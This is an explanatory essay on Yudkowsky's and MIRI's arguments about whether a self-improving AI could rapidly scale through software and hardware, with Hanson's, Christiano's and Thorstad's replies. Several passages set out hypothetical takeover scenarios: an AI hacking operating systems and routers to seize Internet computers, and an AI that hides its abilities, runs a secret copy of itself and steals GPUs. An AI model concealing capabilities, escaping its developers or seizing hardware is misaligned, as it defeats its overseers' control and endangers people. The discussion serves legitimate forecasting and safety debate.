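# Yudkowsky and MIRI on whether an AI could rapidly scale itself with more computing hardware

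## The question, and Yudkowsky's answer in the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI researcher and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI that is more capable than people. Since the 1990s he has argued that an AI able to improve itself could quickly far surpass human ability. This raises the question of how much of that improvement would come from more or faster computers, and how much from better software on existing computers.

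Yudkowsky worked out an answer at length in late 2008, in a debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They argued in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson agreed that machine intelligence might speed up the world economy enormously, but he doubted that one AI, starting small, could race ahead of everybody else.

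In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, which makes it better at making the next improvement. A hard takeoff, which Yudkowsky also calls "FOOM", is an AI's rise from roughly human ability or below to far above it, too fast for people to react. In 2008 he had weeks or hours in mind, not years. A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power much larger than a newly capable AI needs, which the AI could quickly expand into.

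An AI could gain from hardware in three different ways, and people often run them together:

- It could use the machines it has better, by rewriting its own programs so that the same chips do more. This takes as long as it takes to write and test the new code.
- It could acquire machines that already exist, by renting them, buying time on them or stealing access. This takes hours or days.
- It could get new chips made. Someone has to design and manufacture them, which takes months or years.

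### The question he asked at seventeen

Yudkowsky first approached the question by thinking about new chips. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls that at seventeen he went around asking what happens to Moore's Law when computers are doing the research. Moore's Law is the observed regular doubling of transistors per chip, which he treated as a doubling of computing speed every eighteen months, or every two years in the earliest versions of his argument. By 2013 he expected better algorithms and existing machines to matter more than new chips.

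His first answer survives in a mailing-list post by Eugene Leitl (1996), who quoted it to disagree with it. He supposed that researchers who run on computers double computing power every two subjective years (two years as they experience them) and think twice as fast after each doubling. The first doubling therefore takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The total approaches four years, at which point computing power would in theory be infinite.

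Hanson (1998) criticized this argument in *Singularity*, ten years before the debate. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but asked whose thinking set the pace. If it was all of humanity's, computer hardware should have improved over the centuries in which the population grew, and it didn't. If it was only the thinking of people who work on computer hardware, doubling their number next year should double the speed of progress, which he did not expect. Damien Sullivan (1998) complained on the same list that the loop was nothing new. Chip designers already used programs to lay out and simulate chips, so each generation of chips was already being used to design the next.

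Yudkowsky (1998) replied within three hours that he had meant the story as an illustration of positive feedback. He agreed that it was implausible as an actual scenario, because nothing justified letting the doublings continue forever and it ignored gains in intelligence as opposed to speed. But he thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have an AI of transhuman ability running within five years. With much less computing power he would probably need ten, but a substantial fraction of the 1998 Internet would be enough. Nobody gave him the project, so the forecast was never tested. At nineteen, he already believed that the world had enough hardware and lacked only the knowledge of how to program it.

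Hanson (1998) was not persuaded. He replied that if Yudkowsky wanted the doubling story to count as a lower bound on future growth, he had to defend it as one.

### "Hard Takeoff"

By 2008 the old question sounded "horrifyingly naive" to Yudkowsky, as he wrote in "Recursive Self-Improvement". He followed that essay with "Hard Takeoff" on 2 December; Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint both. He still expected an intelligence explosion, but he now thought it would come mainly from the AI repeatedly improving its own thinking methods, with chips playing a secondary role.

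If a capable AI designs a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories than the one its own memory uses, it can install the new algorithm and become a slightly better designer for its next task. Writing a chess program wouldn't improve it in this way. People have never been able to upgrade themselves like this, and they invented farming, science and computers with more or less the same brains.

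To show what such a loop does to growth, Yudkowsky used a bond. If the owner spends the interest, a bond that pays $10 a year has paid $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three:

y = m × t

Here y is the total so far, t is time and m is the fixed yearly return. If the owner puts the interest into more bonds, the speed of growth depends on how much has already piled up:

dy/dt = m × y

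The left-hand side is the rate at which y grows. The solution is compound interest, y = e^(m×t), leaving out the starting amount. The only change is that the output goes back in as input; the bonds themselves are no better than before.

For an AI the chain is longer, since better algorithms lead to better knowledge, which leads to better algorithms, with jumps and snags along the way. Yudkowsky argued that when a chain like this feeds back into itself, it should either peter out because improvements stop yielding further improvements, or go FOOM. A gentle takeoff, he thought, would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right shape. He cited as historical evidence that evolution's steady pressure improved hominid brains at a steady or rising rate, with no visible slowdown before the human level. Human brains then produced roughly exponential progress while barely changing. He saw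 no reasonable way to combine those two processes into one that moves at a human pace.

The mathematical argument is weaker than it looks, because the equation dy/dt = m × y does not imply that growth must either fizzle or explode. For any positive m, it gives steady exponential growth at a rate set by m, which nobody had measured. Later in the debate, Yudkowsky offered dy/dt = log y as another example of a loop, but in that equation, once y is above 1, it grows only a little faster than a straight line. When readers pressed him, he put the claim in a more defensible way, saying that the possible speeds of AI progress cover a huge range, that people can keep up with only a narrow band of them, and that nothing makes AI progress fall within that band. This is an argument about odds, and it is reasonable if the range is that wide. He also wrote that he did not believe any mathematics could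 predict the course of a hard takeoff in numbers, and that he would stick to qualitative predictions.

Chips play little part in this argument. Yudkowsky mentioned Moore's Law as a possible T-shirt slogan, to make the point that its curve would be unlikely to keep its shape if the improving computers were doing the research. He then added that "hardware improvement is in some ways the least interesting factor here". He had much more to say about hardware that was already available.

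### Taking over the machines that exist

Yudkowsky imagined a middling AI running on a cluster of a thousand processors. It is improving itself, but so slowly that the changes it has already identified will take fifty years. It then finds weaknesses in the code of operating systems and routers, and takes over all the poorly defended computers on the Internet. Yudkowsky also allowed for a legal version, in which the AI finds a service with practically unlimited demand, rents huge amounts of computing power, and uses half of that power to earn the rent.

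How much this helps depends on the software. With a stupid algorithm, thousands of times more computing power brings only a small gain. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common-sense knowledge by hand, even on a machine the size of the Moon. By contrast, humans seem to have gained a lot from brains only about three times as large as those of a standard primate of the same size. For an AI somewhere in between, he guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make its improvement work ten times faster.

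Taken literally, those numbers shorten fifty years to five. That is fast but not a hard takeoff, which would also require feedback. Every later improvement to the code runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it helps more than it would have before, including with finding the next improvement. Yudkowsky compared the effect to stacking uranium. The atoms behave as they always did, but in a bigger pile each neutron has a better chance of hitting another atom, and past a certain size the reaction keeps itself going. He said that seizing computers is a one-time gain and not itself recursive. It matters because it could push an AI that was already improving slowly into improving explosively, though it would not do this for an AI that is "just stupid."

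He also said that hominid brains grew about fivefold over five million years, while a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He gave no calculation for the five-minute figure, which assumes that the software can spread over thousands of scattered machines and still work as one mind.

Yudkowsky suspected that ordinary computers held another overhang, which an AI could exploit without acquiring more hardware. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran at two billion cycles a second. The brain can therefore take only about a hundred consecutive steps each second, and he thought much of its vast parallel wiring was there to make up for this slowness. A well-designed mind on a midsize cluster might then think far faster than a person while using less total computing power. In a comment under one of Hanson's posts,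 he guessed that a mind about as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of the day, maybe even one from 1996. He called this "just a very rough eyeball estimate", and it rested mainly on his low opinion of evolution as a designer of brains. If it was anywhere near right, a poorly designed AI could gain enormously from better software before it needed anyone else's computers.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI gets new hardware only late, once it is already very clever. It would order custom proteins over the Internet, with a 72-hour turnaround, and use them to build its own molecular machinery, so it would not need an ordinary chip factory. Hanson replied that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it is for an AI to build its equipment undetected. He also pointed out how much intelligence the scenario requires, since a "week-old box" that has done nothing visible except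 mail-order some proteins would have to know enough to out-build the rest of the world.

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a post of 3 December, Yudkowsky accepted one case in which extra machines would not set off an explosion. The AI would either be "already using huge amounts of available hardware" or scale very badly, so a hundred times more hardware would not make it go FOOM. Its programmers might then push it up to average human ability fairly smoothly. He thought this less likely than an explosion from a cruder start, and conceded that it would count against him to some degree if it happened. The concession was useful because most of the argument offered little that anyone could check later.

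### Engineers who run on their own chips

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, kept repeating Sullivan's earlier point that Moore's Law must already be recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky (2008) responded with a test in *Sustained Strong Recursion*.

In a strong feedback loop, extra input leads to further growth. A man who normally spends everything he earns might buy a single $10,000 bond that pays him an extra $500 a year. He has used his earnings to raise his earning power, but this isn't a strong loop, because if he were given another $10,000, he would spend it and his later income would stay the same. Someone who habitually invests half of any unexpected money would end up with a higher income, which would give them more to invest and raise their income again.

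Yudkowsky considered what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers from 1998, or if they were given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they got the speed but none of the knowledge. He guessed that not much would change. Chips would double in speed every nineteen months with the old computers, or every seventeen with the new ones, instead of every eighteen. Computing power did not seem to be what held the engineers back, and Intel presumably spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would string together more of the old machines and barely notice the cost. He said he didn't work at Intel and invited anyone who did to correct him.

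Then he changed one thing. Suppose the engineers are themselves software, running on the chips they make, along with everyone else in the economy, and suppose their robot hands and sensors speed up too. Moore's Law in the ordinary world says that computing speed s grows exponentially with time, s = e^t. Yudkowsky assumed that what really drives it is the time researchers *experience*, which he called y. For people made of flesh the two kinds of time are the same. For people made of software, experienced time passes at whatever speed the chips run, and that speed depends on how much time they have already experienced:

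dy/dt = s = e^y

The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so their next eighteen months of work take nine by the calendar, and the eighteen after that take four and a half. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... adds up to 36 months, at which point the speed is infinite. The exact solution of the equation, y = −ln(C − t), shoots up to infinity in the same way at a finite time C. (It gets there a bit sooner, after about 26 months, because in the equation the chips improve continuously and the engineers don't have to wait for a whole doubling before they speed up.)

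Yudkowsky noted that physics does not permit infinite computation in finite time, so the speedup has to slow at some point. He also considered a case in which chip-making would stall for ten years in the ordinary world, from 2020 to 2030. Engineers running as software would need ten years of their own subjective time to solve the same problem. If they had started at human speed in 2008, they would be running 256 times faster when they reached it, and the stall would last about two weeks by an outside clock.

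The same change that hardly affected Intel has a drastic effect here. If the engineers receive chips from six doublings ahead but no new knowledge, growth as seen from outside speeds up by a factor of 64 (2^6). The engineers might notice only that the planets seemed to move more slowly across the sky.

Yudkowsky insisted that none of this was going to happen. He thought it unclear how a whole civilization would get onto its own chips, and said that once there it would also use cheap computing power for other things, such as running more researchers. "Above all", he wrote, somebody would try to make the software minds more intelligent, which the scenario leaves out. Running a mind faster does not make it smarter, and a chimpanzee with a hundred years to work cannot do what a person does in ninety-five. He called Moore's Law a red herring for much the same reason. In his view, nobody could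 use it to forecast when AI would arrive, and AI could arrive even if it stopped. He left the question of how long it would last to people better qualified, since it didn't interest him very much.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson had opened the debate by imagining a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He said loops like this are common, because tools of one type help improve tools of another, which help improve the first. When conditions are right, a whole set of tools sometimes improves quickly together, but these bursts usually end soon. By his count, only three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His best real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built early versions of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s, expressly to help them make better tools.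 Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson turned this into a complaint about definitions. If "recursive" means that growth accelerates, Yudkowsky has to show that a self-improving AI would be recursive. If it means a loop in which each factor encourages the next, he has to show that the loop accelerates, because plenty don't. Hanson also called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models. He didn't list them there, but an economist would look for things like investment, labour and diminishing returns. In the software-engineer story, chip speed alone drives everything.

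Yudkowsky conceded more than his slogans suggest. He replied that most AIs won't improve rapidly, and that a process applied to itself can stay stuck "for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded. A self-optimizing compiler is a simple example. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler can be run on its own code. This makes it faster once, but running it again gains nothing, because the faster compiler still applies the same optimizations. Engelbart had a similar problem, because his tools helped only a little in making the next tools, which was too little to build on.

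Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that loops often stall, but they could not use the equations to predict which ones would. dy/dt = e^y explodes because Yudkowsky put an exponential into it. Whether an AI that rewrites its own software behaves like the compiler or like the engineers on their own chips is an empirical question about software. Yudkowsky finally suggested asking of any system whether much more or much less computing power would change its progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson asked what counts as "tremendous", and did not see how to carry a definition over from a very simple model to a realistic one. For Intel, the change would be a small fraction if the guess of one month in eighteen is right, but in 2008 nobody had a self-improving AI to test.

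## The 2013 report: what an AI gains from more machines and from better software

Five years after the debate, MIRI published *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In *New report*, the post announcing it, Yudkowsky called it a compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to the exchange with Hanson. It is about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its improved thinking, or what that thinking earns, to improve itself again. An AI can invest in computing power, which also changes the returns on its other investments.

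### The factor k

Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics, k, to describe whether reinvestment sustains itself. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows with each generation of neutrons if k is above 1.

How fast the reaction grows also depends on how soon the new neutrons arrive. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, which produced the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that are released late, when fission products break down. With the same k from prompt neutrons alone, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and that nobody understood minds well enough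 to calculate k for an AI as Fermi could for uranium. But the delay matters for hardware too, because an AI would benefit from rewriting its code much sooner than from a chip factory, which takes years to deliver.

In the first of his three scenarios, k is below 1 and the result is a fizzle. The argument for this is that most problems take exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts in an amount of work w gets back only log(w). Reinvesting that hardly helps. If w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908 (using natural logarithms), the next, log(1,000 + 6.908), is 6.915, and after that the figure barely changes. In such a world, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would get little more done than one. Moore's Law would break down partly because faster chips achieved so little that Intel had no reason to build new factories.

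Yudkowsky called the case where k is slightly above 1 "combustion". The world economy has behaved this way for decades, growing roughly exponentially by reinvesting what it produces. In this scenario, any single AI contributes little compared with billions of people, so AI raises the growth rate gradually and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the description was fair.

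Yudkowsky himself believed in the third scenario, an explosion, in which k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. The first AI to reach that point rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on servers that give it orders of magnitude more computing power. It starts building new hardware only when these quick gains run out, using mail-order proteins as in the 2008 story. He was now less definite about the timing, and wrote that the AI might take months or years, or days or seconds, to get from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence.

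### Why new chips come last

The reason for this order is in a footnote about interest rates. If an AI can keep reinvesting its gains, it should choose whatever multiplies them fastest per unit of time. Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour, which is a gain of a tenth of one percent. A year has 8,760 hours, so the hourly investment grows to

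1.001^8760 ≈ 6,300

times its starting value. It ends the year more than sixty times ahead of the other, having passed the 100-fold mark after a little over six months.

Code changes come first under this rule because they produce gains soonest. Yudkowsky called buying processor time an intermediate case, and noted that it also increases the gains from later code changes. He expected an AI to turn to Intel-style factories only if everything else had stalled before it found a way to do without them. This was one reason he took care to separate his views from any forecast that Moore's Law would continue. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the slow pace of building new hardware as one of two reasons to focus on software in the near term.

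The arithmetic depends on the hourly gains continuing. Yudkowsky accepted that code changes would eventually reach a limit, but he didn't say where. If the gains stopped after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, they would have multiplied the AI's ability by only 2.7, and the 100-fold investment would have increased it much more. The footnote is a good argument about what an AI would try first, but it doesn't show how far the AI would get before it needed more machines.

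### More minds, larger minds and better minds

An AI that acquires more machines still has to choose what to run on them. It could run more copies of itself, run one mind faster, or run a larger mind. Yudkowsky compared these options with improving the mind's design, and ranked them like this:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Yudkowsky ranked extra copies last because work often has to happen in sequence. A hundred people working for one year can't match ten people working for ten years. A fast processor can also imitate several slow ones working side by side, but the reverse isn't always true. Greater size helps more than greater numbers for a similar reason. Splitting a processor into ten parts that can exchange only a little data never improves its performance and often makes it much worse. He doubted that ten times as many researchers would be a net gain if each had a brain a fifth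 the size.

Yudkowsky's evidence for the gains from better design came mostly from computing. A ten-year-old computer with modern algorithms usually beats a modern computer with ten-year-old algorithms. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 when running at 11.8 billion operations a second, and the later program Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202 when running at 2.4 billion. He added that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual work.

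His evidence that groups scale badly was weaker. He cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than fifty thousand people over the Internet. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and added a note that this substantially weakened the evidence. He also pointed out that AIs could copy skills from one another, which the chess players could not do. So a crowd of people may be a poor guide to what many copies of one AI could do.

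Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who also wrote for MIRI, gave copies a larger role in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012). They described a "computing overhang" that would develop if computing kept getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proved very hard to write. When somebody wrote it, there would be enough cheap hardware for AIs to outnumber people quickly, and perhaps to think thousands of times faster. The overhang would be larger the longer Moore's Law continued before the software was written.

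Yudkowsky thought a single project might be able to buy enough hardware anyway. A crude estimate, based on the number of synapses in seven billion human brains and how often they fire, gives humanity about 10^26 operations a second. He thought this greatly overstated the computing power an AI would have to compete with. Most people aren't scientists, and those who are spend years in school, sleep at night and pass on what they know by talking. Allowing for this, he suspected that a moderately well-funded project could match the computing power humanity actually applies to a problem such as designing better AI, but he gave no figure.

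### What brain size shows

Some people argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible because each step up in intelligence will need exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He argued that the brain's algorithms improved over the roughly five million years between Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, and modern people, and that running the better algorithms did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size.

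Yudkowsky thought most of the difference between chimpanzee and human brains lay in the algorithms. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if making a chimpanzee brain four times larger were enough to make it human, he argued, evolution would have produced humans much sooner.

Yudkowsky inferred from the growth of the human brain that better software can make extra hardware more worth having. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If more thinking were of little use, or more neurons added little to thinking, the brain should shrink to save energy. Brains instead grew over human evolution, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worth having. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on it overall.

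An AI also gets more out of a better algorithm when it has more machines to run it on. Yudkowsky gave the example of a $1 million innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1%. The innovation would be a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million, which might gain $100,000 from it, but a great one for a company worth $1 billion, which might gain $10 million.

As Yudkowsky concluded, the history of the brain is consistent with an AI making large gains on existing computers. But it provides little support for any more precise claim. He acknowledged that the record gives almost no information about how much intelligence increases when hardware grows but algorithms stay the same. He also wasn't sure why brains stopped growing at four times the size. Difficult births may have set a limit, but Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

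### When hardware might be enough, or run out

Yudkowsky thought this feedback loop might not die down as most do, and he allowed that an AI might go FOOM "just by adding vastly more computing power." The extra computing power could push k from below 1 to above 1, as in his 2008 comparison with a pile of uranium. In his scenario, an AI can already improve itself significantly, but not enough to keep going. An incautious group with a lot of computing power gets excited about the early results and runs the AI on a hundred thousand times as much hardware.

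In the 2008 story the AI had to take over other people's computers, but here its own developers supply them. Yudkowsky saw very little way to estimate how likely this was, and said he knew relatively little about size as a kind of investment. This leaves a large gap in the theory, because hardware matters most in this case.

He was also unsure about an AI with few machines left to expand onto. Friends had suggested that the first advanced AI might think slowly even while using a large fraction of the world's computing power, and would then have to wait for faster chips. In 2008 he had accepted that an AI already using huge amounts of hardware might not undergo an intelligence explosion if it got more. In 2013 he pointed out that such an AI could still improve its software. If it needs that much hardware just to think slowly, its algorithms are probably poor, so it has more to gain from better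 ones, and every improvement would run on all those machines. Deliberately building a slow AI on vast hardware, to give people time to react, might therefore not slow the takeoff at all.

Yudkowsky found this case hard to analyze because he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms. He couldn't rule it out, though, and called himself "generally uncertain about this point." In his reply, he assumes the AI is good enough at computer science to find the better algorithms, even if it thinks more slowly than the people who built it.

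### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that nobody had given strong enough evidence to expect such rapid growth. His detailed criticism is of the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, but his objections are also relevant to Yudkowsky's case.

One objection is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's Law held only because the industry kept adding people and money. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and an AI that took over the research would still face the harder ideas that remain.

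Yudkowsky had tried to answer this kind of objection with his 2008 argument that human evolution shows no visible slowdown. By his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from Australopithecus to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to reach modern humans. He granted that selection for intelligence had probably become stronger, which could hide some slowing. But a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a population, so if the benefits had become tiny, such mutations would rarely have spread.

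This is reasonable evidence that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve on the way to humans, but it can't show what happens beyond them. Thorstad criticizes Chalmers for generalizing from one moment in the history of computing, and the same criticism applies here, though Yudkowsky drew on a longer stretch of history. Yudkowsky argued that there was no known reason for the difficulty to jump just past the human level. He also thought there must be a lot of room to improve on human minds, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. That may well be right, but we can't infer from it how much room there is or how fast an AI could use it.

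Thorstad disputes the claim that fast growth will continue until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky's scenario also requires less growth than that, only enough for the AI to build its own advanced technology without human factories. He considered what happened afterward mostly irrelevant to policy, so diminishing returns after that point would come too late to help.

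Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the growth rate of software progress on fixed hardware keeps rising if and only if a measure of returns exceeds 1. Ideas becoming harder to find lowers this measure but need not bring it down to 1. The measure resembles k but sets a higher bar, because a k slightly above 1 gives only steady exponential growth. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, finds such an explosion plausible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses Yudkowsky's phrase "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and concludes that the returns to software research may be high enough, though the evidence is not conclusive. Yudkowsky had conceded that his own model made only vague qualitative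 predictions.

Thorstad's other main objection is about hardware. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential growth in computing power went with only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration.

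Yudkowsky had made the same observation about chess, where a fixed program's rating rises in equal steps as its computing power grows exponentially. This is part of why he emphasized software over hardware, so the objection does little to weaken the case for an intelligence explosion driven mainly by better code. Whether growth is "linear" also depends on the scale. Every 400 points of chess rating multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so equal steps in rating are exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither the rating nor the odds measures how much better a system has become at designing AI, which is what determines k.

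The objection is more damaging to the idea that hardware alone could start an explosion. If every tenfold increase in computing power brings the same modest gain, a one-time hundred-thousandfold increase brings five of those gains. That might be enough for an AI already close to sustaining its own improvement, but not for one far from it. Yudkowsky could answer that past programs are a poor guide because they couldn't redesign themselves, but then they can't be evidence for his view either.

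Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole runs only ten times faster. Mines, power supplies and chip factories are obvious slow parts, and Yudkowsky left new chips until last for that reason. He had also considered slow scientific equipment. He wrote that astronomers who thought twice as fast might just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. But most laboratories close at night, which suggested to him that the researchers' thinking was the limit in most fields. He conceded that the wait for new instruments might keep growth from becoming explosive, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile. In AI research the scarce instrument may be computers, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that the outcome depends crucially on how well extra thinking can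 substitute for them.

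## Restatements after deep learning, from AlphaGo Zero to "AGI Ruin" (2017 to 2022)

In the 2010s AI began to advance mainly through deep learning. Researchers train a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable values, by changing those values slightly after each batch of examples, a method called gradient descent. Larger networks trained with more computing power usually do better. Most of this work runs on GPUs, which chipmakers first designed for computer graphics, or on TPUs, which Google designed for neural networks.

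Hardware mattered more to AI progress than Yudkowsky's earlier writing had suggested. He still expected a hard takeoff, but he now thought something much like it could happen even if an AI didn't rewrite its own code.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It passed the human level after three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had doubted that an AI's basic design mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialized parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better than its predecessors, with a simpler design.

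Within two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument was mostly about self-improvement, but AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM." He also admitted that he had lost money betting against such fast progress.

Yudkowsky gave only one hardware figure, the four TPUs that the finished program used to play. He did not say how much hardware the training took. AlphaGo Zero played millions of practice games, many at the same time, so with a tenth of the machines, training might have taken a month instead of three days. Yudkowsky did suggest that rivals might be unable to copy the program because Google's TPUs weren't generally available, but this concerns which people have chips, not how an AI might get them. Daniel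 Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating networks, which he described as a very simple standard design "plus tons of compute".

Hanson answered that the dispute was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of computer science's simple tools that beat people at narrow jobs, such as sorting lists. Most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, so he doubted that finding one last tool would let its owner get far ahead of everyone else. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

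Go is weak evidence about breadth, because a program can generate all its own practice games. But Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks too long, and GPT-3 soon showed that one simple design could handle many kinds of task. GPT-3 used a great deal of hardware, which makes it a poor example for anyone who wants to credit the software alone.

### Christiano's case for a smoother rise

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up the case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". He and Yudkowsky debated the issue in an online chat in September 2021, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November.

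Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current growth.

Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. He expected AI to speed up AI research a little at first and later to double its pace. The pace might double again after six months, and again after three. Yudkowsky had proposed a similar series of shrinking doublings as a teenager, but Christiano emphasized how the series starts. He argued that AI should overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are, so its abilities would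 then be doubling in about a year, not in ten seconds. If one system could go FOOM in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month and would have got there first.

Christiano also expected people to build enormous amounts of new hardware before any takeoff. He estimated that research and development spending was about $100 billion a year for hardware and $10 billion for AI, and guessed that such spending would reach trillions, so that a newcomer could not leap ahead as DeepMind had in Go. Yudkowsky had conceded a similar case in 2008, in which an AI already uses so much hardware that adding more doesn't set off an explosion.

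Yudkowsky replied that spending on this scale sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought regulation would stop AI from earning enough to justify it, and expected the economy to grow normally until an AI suddenly killed everyone. The investment boom since then looks much more like Christiano's forecast. But Yudkowsky also argued that all this money might not go to the design that mattered. Someone could spend $1 billion on computing for the right design before anybody else had spent $100 million on it, much as the Wright brothers succeeded outside the main transport industries.

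He then argued that once developers have a working artificial brain, they can use existing hardware to make it a hundred times larger, by adding a hundred times as many GPUs, and to run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster. The AI may then have more effective brainpower than its developers put into designing it, and so be able to design a smarter successor.

In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a company uses an AI to improve itself, likes the results and gives it ten times as much GPU time. The AI becomes much more general and realizes that it should hide its abilities. It sets up a secret copy elsewhere on the Internet, which steals more GPUs, runs experiments and becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky offered this as a way that an AI with nearly all the right technology could have little effect on the world until shortly before a takeoff. He warned readers not to treat it as the one story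 his view depended on.

### Two disputed comparisons

Christiano had also argued that an AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the nuclear pile analogy from his 2013 report, saying there is a "very huge gap" between how a pile behaves when k, its neutron multiplication factor, is 0.999 and when it is 1.001.

The gap is real, but it doesn't show that the change would be fast. At a k of 1.001, each round of improvement adds a tenth of a percent, so doubling takes about 693 rounds:

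1.001^693 ≈ 2

This takes about half a day if each round lasts a minute, but thirteen years if each round lasts a week, perhaps because somebody has to train a new network each time. A hard takeoff requires either short rounds or a k that rises well above 1 soon after crossing it. Christiano could accept the nuclear comparison and still expect people to have years of warning.

Yudkowsky also took the step from chimpanzees to humans as proof that a small change in design can bring a huge range of new abilities. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a simple improvement could easily go unused for a long time, whereas AI companies are trying to make useful systems and would make such an improvement early. Yudkowsky accepted that this difference should change the curve of progress somewhat, but not that it made the curve smooth.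 Astral Codex Ten partly sided with Christiano, giving the chimpanzee example little weight. That seems right for predicting speed, though the example still shows that such jumps are possible.

Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. A sudden enough rush to buy hardware could produce a jump even if better hardware normally brings steady gains.

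### Forecasts from a required amount of computing

If more computing power makes AI more capable, one way to forecast human-level AI is to estimate how much computing power it needs and when people will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match a human brain and how much computation it would take to train, and combined these estimates with expected improvements in hardware and algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

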